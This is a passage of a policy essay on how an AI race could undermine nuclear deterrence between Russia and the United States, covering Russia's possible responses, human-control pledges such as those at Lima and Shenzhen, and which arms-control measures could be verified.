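Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground and could survive a direct nuclear hit, so using AI to locate them would help an attacker little. Cutting communications between leaders and their nuclear forces might not prevent retaliation either. British missile submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the captain to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed, and Russia has Perimeter, a system reportedly designed to enable retaliation if its leaders are killed. Even a perfect missile shield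 would not stop a nuclear weapon delivered by underwater drone or smuggled in years earlier.

In the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), James Fearon argues that even a country with an enormous economic and conventional military advantage from AGI could not safely invade a well-prepared nuclear power. He worries more that AGI could help small groups make weapons of mass destruction.

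Winter-Levy and Lalwani also note that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic power, yet struggle to make it do anything it strongly opposes. This is good evidence that wealth alone does not cancel out nuclear weapons, but weaker evidence about AI that could find and destroy them, because no country has ever faced a rival with that ability.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Govind Pimpale takes the opposing view that a large AI lead could make a disarming strike possible. Even a strike that did not fully disarm Russia might tempt some strategists. If AI let the United States destroy 90% of Russia's roughly 1,800 deployed strategic warheads, about 180 would remain, while destroying 99% would leave about 18. Most academic deterrence theorists consider either number an intolerable risk. But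 American policy has long aimed to limit the damage from a nuclear war, and its supporters see a great difference between losing twenty cities and losing two. A president who agreed might take more risks in a crisis even without believing that a strike would fully disarm Russia.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani make an exception for progress so fast that AI creates new threats faster than other countries can adapt. Suppose new software let the United States track most of Russia's launchers within six months, while Russia needed two years to change its patrols and build decoys. Russia would be unusually vulnerable for eighteen months, and might not know it, because nothing visible would have changed.

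Generous and colleagues consider the same problem from the American side. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade, and a weakness that AI finds may be impossible to fix. They suggest preparing many ways to retaliate, including some that the United States developed but chose not to deploy. They admit this could start an arms race. Russia's Poseidon and Burevestnik already follow similar logic, although Russia designed them to get past missile defences, not AI.

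Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that a state could attack because it feared a rival would soon be able to disarm it, even if that fear was unfounded. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that a state in this position might feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first". Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when nobody knows what anyone else has. She thinks a faster and more open race might shorten that period. But governments in a race have strong reasons to hide their progress, so the race is more likely to be fast than open.

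### What could Russia do?

Most of this debate concerns the United States and China. MIRI's analysis of MAIM, for example, leaves out cases where only one side can threaten the other's AI. Hendrycks and Khoja do discuss Russia. They suggest that a country with a weak AI programme "might prefer outright preventive war" if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

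Russian officials seem to have said very little in public about superintelligence, or about what they would do if the United States came close to it. The closest example is Putin's 2017 remark that the leader in AI would rule the world, but he was talking about AI in general. Russia's decision not to try to match the leaders suggests he did not mean it literally, or that he thought Russia could not win.

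A nuclear threat is the one option that Russia's lag in AI would hardly affect, because Russia can already destroy the United States with its existing missiles. Winter-Levy argues that confrontations between nuclear powers depend less on their relative strength than on which side is willing to run more risk. But Russia would struggle to convince Washington that it would accept its own destruction to stop an AI system that might not work. The threat would become more believable as the United States neared a decisive lead, but Russia would then have less time to make it. Russia's nuclear doctrine also has no condition for nuclear use that clearly covers a foreign AI project.

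Carrying out the threat would be far worse for Russia than making it. If Russia had a 1% chance of disarming the United States, which is probably generous given America's submarines, the prize would have to be worth 100 times the damage from a nuclear war under Tan's formula. If Russian leaders thought living under American dominance would be half as bad as that war, the prize would still have to be worth 50 times the damage. A strike would make sense only if they considered dominance about as bad as nuclear war.

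Sabotage would be less dangerous, and Russia could try it without admitting responsibility. Data centres are hard to hide because of their size and heat, and Hendrycks and Khoja consider security at most AI companies lax. *The Manhattan Trap* notes that a single attack could do more damage if the United States moved its best chips and researchers to one secure site to prevent theft. Russia might prefer stealing a model to destroying one, though it would still need enough chips to run it.

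If Russia sabotaged an American AI project, the United States could not respond in kind, because Russia has no frontier AI project to sabotage. Washington would have to retaliate against something else, such as Russian power stations or military networks. It might also blame Russia for a Chinese attack. Delaying an American project by a few months would not be worth it for Moscow if the operation led to a war.

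Russia could instead rely on China, which has far better AI and its own reasons to stop the United States from dominating. Moscow could share intelligence with Beijing, keep using Chinese models, and let China take most of the risk of carrying out sabotage. But China might win the race itself, leaving Russia dependent on a much stronger neighbour, or make a deal with Washington that ignored Russian interests.

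Waiting is Russia's most likely choice, because its arsenal still works and nobody knows whether a decisive lead is possible. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends something similar for the United States, which it says should become more resilient and keep its options open whether or not it wins the AI race. For Russia, that could mean keeping more submarines at sea, putting nets over the roads its launchers use, and having several separate ways to send a launch order, none of which requires advanced AI.

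Russia would find it harder to wait if an American breakthrough seemed close during a crisis, when it had no time to build anything. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to fire, and they share Horowitz's concern that weaker states might automate launch decisions. Russia could then loosen its launch rules, raising the risk that a false alarm leads to war, even if no one had decided to start one.

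## What agreements could reduce the danger, and what stands in their way?

The most achievable AI agreement is a pledge that humans rather than AI will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Russia has not joined such a pledge, and it would do little to reassure a Russian government that fears better American tracking would help the United States destroy its missiles. Agreements seem more useful when they cover things the other side can see, such as missile launches, damaged radars and how close drones come. They would require the kind of talks that Moscow and Washington have hardly held since New START expired.

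### Who has promised human control?

The United States promised in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 to keep a person "in the loop" for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France have made similar commitments. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

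The American promise is broader than the Lima statement because it also covers the analysis that informs a president. Under the Lima wording, a country could let software read every sensor, declare that an attack is under way and recommend a response, as long as a leader gave the order. Both the promise and the Lima statement are political statements. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments have still not formally committed to renouncing automated launch.

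Russia takes part in wider discussions about the risks of AI but has not publicly backed the American and Chinese position, according to the Ukrainian news site Glavnoe. Fakti.bg's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals* attributes this caution to Moscow's worry that formal limits on nuclear command could reduce its freedom of action. Perimeter may be another reason, because a Russian pledge would invite questions about what the officers in the bunker do, which Moscow has kept secret for decades. Russia may also be waiting to get something in return for a pledge that would require little of it.

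### The summit in Shenzhen

On 11 November 2026 the South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that China, Russia and the United States were discussing AI in nuclear command and hoped to agree on controlling its use, according to Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026). Officials had been working on an agenda for several weeks. One source thought an AI agreement would be easy because it would mostly repeat what the three governments had already said. Glavnoe also lists a less likely option, a ban on cyberattacks or AI-enabled attacks against nuclear command systems.

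Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the last of their declaration's four points, they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

The full text of the three leaders' declaration does not mention AI. Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the text in English, and Interfax gives it in Russian. Interfax-Ukraine's *China, US and Russia agree to boost oil product output, supplies* describes the same four points from the version on the Chinese Foreign Ministry's website. *'No winners in nuclear war'* (Hilotin, 2026) reports that the leaders also pledged closer cooperation on AI, but any such pledge was made outside the declaration. Trump said that he and Xi agreed it was good to have guardrails for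 AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), but his remark did not commit Russia to anything.

The nuclear part of the declaration contains less than a statement the same three countries made with Britain and France in January 2022. The White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022) includes the same sentence about nuclear war. In the full text, published by TASS, the five governments also said they would strengthen their measures against unauthorised or unintended use and that their weapons were not aimed at one another. About seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and within days Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on special alert.

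The declaration left out a promise on AI that one of the South China Morning Post's unnamed sources had considered easy, and it is unclear why. The sources may have exaggerated how far the talks had got, or Moscow may have objected. The officials also had little time, because in the week before the summit China's Foreign Ministry was still saying that there was no final decision on whether the leaders would meet.

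They also did not set a date for the nuclear dialogue. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the three countries would keep coordinating at the working level. Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it. Xi urged the three countries to set up mechanisms for preventing and managing crises, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*. Such mechanisms could cover several of the measures discussed below, if officials ever turn the idea into a proposal.

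### Votes at the United Nations

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which calls for human control over nuclear command and opposes letting AI start a nuclear strike by itself. More than 110 countries voted for it. Pravda.Ru, a Russian news site, reports that no nuclear-armed state did and that these states objected to vague wording that might restrict military development.

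The United States had already promised much of what the resolution calls for, so a government's refusal to support it is poor evidence that the government wants machines to launch its missiles. Nuclear powers usually prefer to write such rules themselves. The five official nuclear powers have been holding closed consultations on AI and strategic stability as part of the review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Pravda.Ru reports, citing the Arms Control Association. The treaty's review conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed document.

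Separate talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions require consensus, so any participant can block a result. Russia opposes a new treaty and says existing humanitarian law is sufficient. The United States has also resisted a binding treaty. In 2023 it promoted a voluntary declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which Russia did not join. Both countries voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2025, although the United States had supported a similar one a year earlier.

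A treaty from the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons might reduce the risk of a drone attacking a bomber or early-warning radar that no person had chosen as a target. But the negotiators have focused on civilians and the laws of war, and a drone piloted by a human can do the same damage to a radar.

### Is human control the easier problem?

Perry World House argues that the military consequences of AI depend on how organisations use it in their training, doctrine and routines. A promise never to let an algorithm decide to launch a nuclear weapon would barely affect that use. Perry World House also argues that public debate tends to start with this launch scenario, which governments have found relatively easy to disavow. Few leaders want to give up the launch decision anyway.

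The pledge of human control does not address the fear that a rival can find hidden missiles, or the quality of the information a leader receives. An American president who personally ordered a first strike because AI had located nearly all of Russia's mobile launchers would have kept the pledge. So would a Russian president who launched in response to a false alarm that his officers had trusted too much to question.

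An agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions would still have some value. It would reassure American officials who worry about Perimeter and make it more embarrassing for a future leader to automate the decision. It might also influence less secure nuclear powers, such as North Korea. Because neither country would have to give up much, it could be a way to start talking about harder subjects.

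A more demanding pledge would specify what human control requires. It could require two warning systems to use separate software, so that one flaw would not affect both, and officers to look at the original sensor data before passing on an alarm. Pravda.Ru also mentions physical safeguards, including isolated launch networks, one-way data links, and mechanical locks that need two keys. The two governments could explain such arrangements to each other, but it is hard to imagine either letting the other's inspectors into a working command post.

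### Contacts since New START

Putin offered to keep New START's limits for another year, but the offer never became an agreement. Lavrov later promised that Russia would respect the limits, but that promise depends on American behaviour. Perry World House names the war in Ukraine and American concern about China's build-up as key obstacles to extending the treaty. Daily Excelsior's *China-Russia Joint Declaration* reports that in May 2026 Putin and Xi criticised the treaty's expiry.

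In the same statement, Russia and China warned that Golden Dome would have "serious negative consequences for international security", the South China Morning Post reported. They also agreed to stay in touch about nuclear arms control. Days earlier, Trump and Xi had agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Russia and the United States were therefore each discussing stability with China while they had no regular nuclear talks with each other.

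Russia and the United States did restore one channel. On 5 February 2026, the day New START expired, US European Command announced after talks in Abu Dhabi about Ukraine that the two countries would resume high-level military dialogue. Officers can use such a channel to explain an exercise or a stray drone, but they have no authority to negotiate limits on weapons.

Before the Shenzhen summit, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said Russia was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament but that China opposed putting it on the agenda, according to Kommersant. The United States wants China included, but China wants Russia and the United States to make large cuts first and has offered talks on nuclear transparency instead. As long as China refuses, Russia can say it is ready for disarmament without giving up any warheads.

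### Why is software hard to inspect?

New START let inspectors choose a missile at short notice and count its warheads. Suppose a country secretly put extra warheads on 5% of its missiles. If inspectors checked ten missiles chosen at random, they would have a 40% chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and 64% if they checked twenty. The country could not remove the extra warheads while inspectors were on their way, because doing so takes specialised equipment and many hours.

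A military could replace a prohibited program in seconds before an inspection and restore it as soon as the inspectors left. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of an approved program and check later that the file was unchanged, but they would still have to confirm that this file was the one connected to the sensors. Reading the program might not help much, because an AI model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that even its developers cannot fully interpret. Testing it would require realistic data, which could reveal what the owner's sensors can see. Inspectors might also learn enough about the system to fool it in the course of verifying it.

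Perry World House thinks people often overstate some of the obstacles. Armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement made now could stay relevant for years even if commercial models change every few months. Companies' standards and testing practices are also partly public, which gives negotiators something to refer to. These points are a good answer to the complaint that AI moves too fast for diplomacy, but they help less with verification, because a public testing standard does not show whether the other side's missile force has applied it.

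For these reasons, an agreement is more likely to work if it limits equipment or behaviour. For example, a country can tell that a drone has flown too close to a submarine without knowing what software the drone runs.

### Which measures could be checked?

| Measure | Fear it addresses | Can the other side check compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared glossary | Misreading the other side's promises and doctrine | There is little to check |
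| Notice of missile launches | Mistaking a test for an attack | Yes, with satellites and radars |
| No attacks on warning systems | Being blinded before a first strike | Usually for physical attacks, though not always who ordered them |
| No interference with nuclear command networks | Losing the ability to give an order | Poorly, unless the victim finds the intrusion |
| Limits on tracking | Losing hidden missiles and submarines | Partly for ships and drones, hardly at all for software |
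| Incidents agreement for autonomous systems | A machine's mistake that looks like an attack | Yes for distance and movement, no for whether a person was in control |
| Slower launch procedures | War by false alarm | Yes if warheads are removed, no if only the orders change |

**A shared glossary** would be the easiest to negotiate. China led the five official nuclear powers in publishing a glossary of nuclear terms in 2015. An AI version could settle whether "human control" means only approving a recommendation or also being able to check it. It could also record the Russian distinction between "automated" and "automatic" systems, which a careless translation can lose. Without a glossary, Russia and the United States could sign the same pledge and mean different things by it, though a glossary would not restrict what anyone builds.

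**Launch notifications** already work between Russia and the United States. Under a 1988 agreement, they give each other at least 24 hours' notice of launches of ICBMs and submarine-launched ballistic missiles, and Russia said it would keep doing so after it suspended New START. China has no such arrangement with the United States, and in July 2026 it drew criticism for testing a missile from a nuclear submarine without the standard notice. According to Glavnoe, Heather Williams of CSIS considered a notification agreement one of the easiest results three-way talks could produce. Russia and the United States could also extend their agreement to tests of long-range cruise missiles. That would cover Burevestnik and lower the risk of a test triggering the clause about massive air attacks in Russia's doctrine.

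In 2000 Russia and the United States agreed to build a centre in Moscow where their officers would share early-warning data, but it never opened. Such a centre would be more useful now that both countries may rely on AI to interpret warnings. If American and Russian AI systems classified the same test launch differently, the officers could look for the error in peacetime.

**A ban on attacking warning systems** would address a danger that the Ukrainian drone strikes exposed. Each side could check for violations, since satellites can photograph a burnt radar and ground stations could monitor whether other satellites keep a minimum distance from early-warning satellites. Radars are harder to protect by agreement because they can also serve conventional operations. Washington would not want to protect radars that help Moscow shoot down American missiles. It also could not promise that Ukraine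 would comply, though it could refuse to provide targeting data for such attacks.

**Non-interference with nuclear command networks** has a precedent too. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems or related communications, if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. That agreement has no expiry date. Adding an explicit ban on cyberattacks would make being caught more politically damaging. If the victim had a 10% chance each year of finding a piece of hidden code, it would have a 65% chance of finding it within ten years, so a spy agency planning a long operation would have to expect discovery.

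But the victim might discover the code during a crisis, and would still have to work out whether it was meant for spying or sabotage. Intelligence agencies would also resist giving up access that might warn them of an attack. A ban on any intrusion would be clearer than a ban on causing damage, but much harder for both governments to accept.

**Limits on tracking** would most directly address Russia's fear of being disarmed, but they are among the hardest to write because the satellites that could find launchers in a war also count them in peacetime. START I, the 1991 treaty that preceded New START, dealt with a similar conflict. It confined mobile launchers to base areas of up to five square kilometres, where the other side could count them, but let them disperse over up to 125,000 square kilometres for exercises or in a crisis. An attacker that did not know where the launchers were would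 need at least 2,500 warheads to cover one such dispersal area, if each warhead could destroy any launcher within 4 km.

That compromise depended on sensors being too poor to follow a launcher after it left its base. Better software would weaken it without any visible violation. Governments could instead limit the equipment used for tracking, for example by keeping American attack submarines and underwater drones out of the waters where Russia's missile submarines patrol. Russia could detect some intruders, but probably not the quietest. The United States would also lose the advantage it has held at sea since the Cold War. A limit on radar satellites would be easier to monitor but even harder to agree on, because private companies and many other governments own such satellites.

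**An incidents agreement** could follow the model of the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which required ships and aircraft to keep clear of each other, banned simulated attacks and set up regular meetings where naval officers could review complaints. A version for autonomous systems could set minimum distances from submarines, bombers and radars, and require each side to answer quickly if the other asked about one of its drones. It would work best if each side were responsible for whatever its machines did, because investigators would then not have to decide whether a person or a program had steered them.

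**Changes in launch posture** would do the most to prevent war by false alarm, but they would be the hardest for Russia to accept. A promise not to launch on warning would leave its silo-based missiles exposed, and nobody could verify the promise because the missiles, crews and radars would look the same whether or not Russia kept it. Storing warheads away from the missiles would be verifiable, but each side would have a reason to start putting them back first in a crisis. If the United States could put back 20 warheads a day and Russia 10, after five days the United States would have 100 more warheads ready and Russia 50. Russia would be more likely to consider such a change after it had put more of its missiles on patrol, where they do not depend on a quick launch.

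### Why would the side that is ahead agree?

Russia wants limits on the technologies in which the United States is stronger. A limit on tracking or missile defence would constrain the United States more than Russia, and American planners also want those technologies for a possible war with China. Russia would have to offer something in exchange, perhaps limits on its tactical nuclear weapons, on Poseidon or on the nuclear anti-satellite weapon that Washington says Russia is developing. Reducing Russian fear is also in the United States' own interest, because a Russian launch on a false alarm would destroy American cities.

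American politics makes a treaty difficult in any case. The Senate has to approve one by a two-thirds vote, and Trump's Republicans lost control of Congress in the November 2026 elections. Charles Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, called the Shenzhen summit "a historic embarrassment". Many Democrats have supported arms control, but they may be reluctant to approve a deal that Trump made with Putin while the war in Ukraine continued. Putin has little reason to trust that the next president would keep it.

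Both governments could act without a treaty. In September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its tactical nuclear weapons and take its bombers off alert. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps about a week later. The two sides removed thousands of weapons from service without years of negotiation, but the pledges did not provide for inspections, and American officials later accused Russia of failing to complete the cuts it had promised. Similar pledges would suit launch notifications or a rule about drones, where each side could see for itself whether the other had kept its word.
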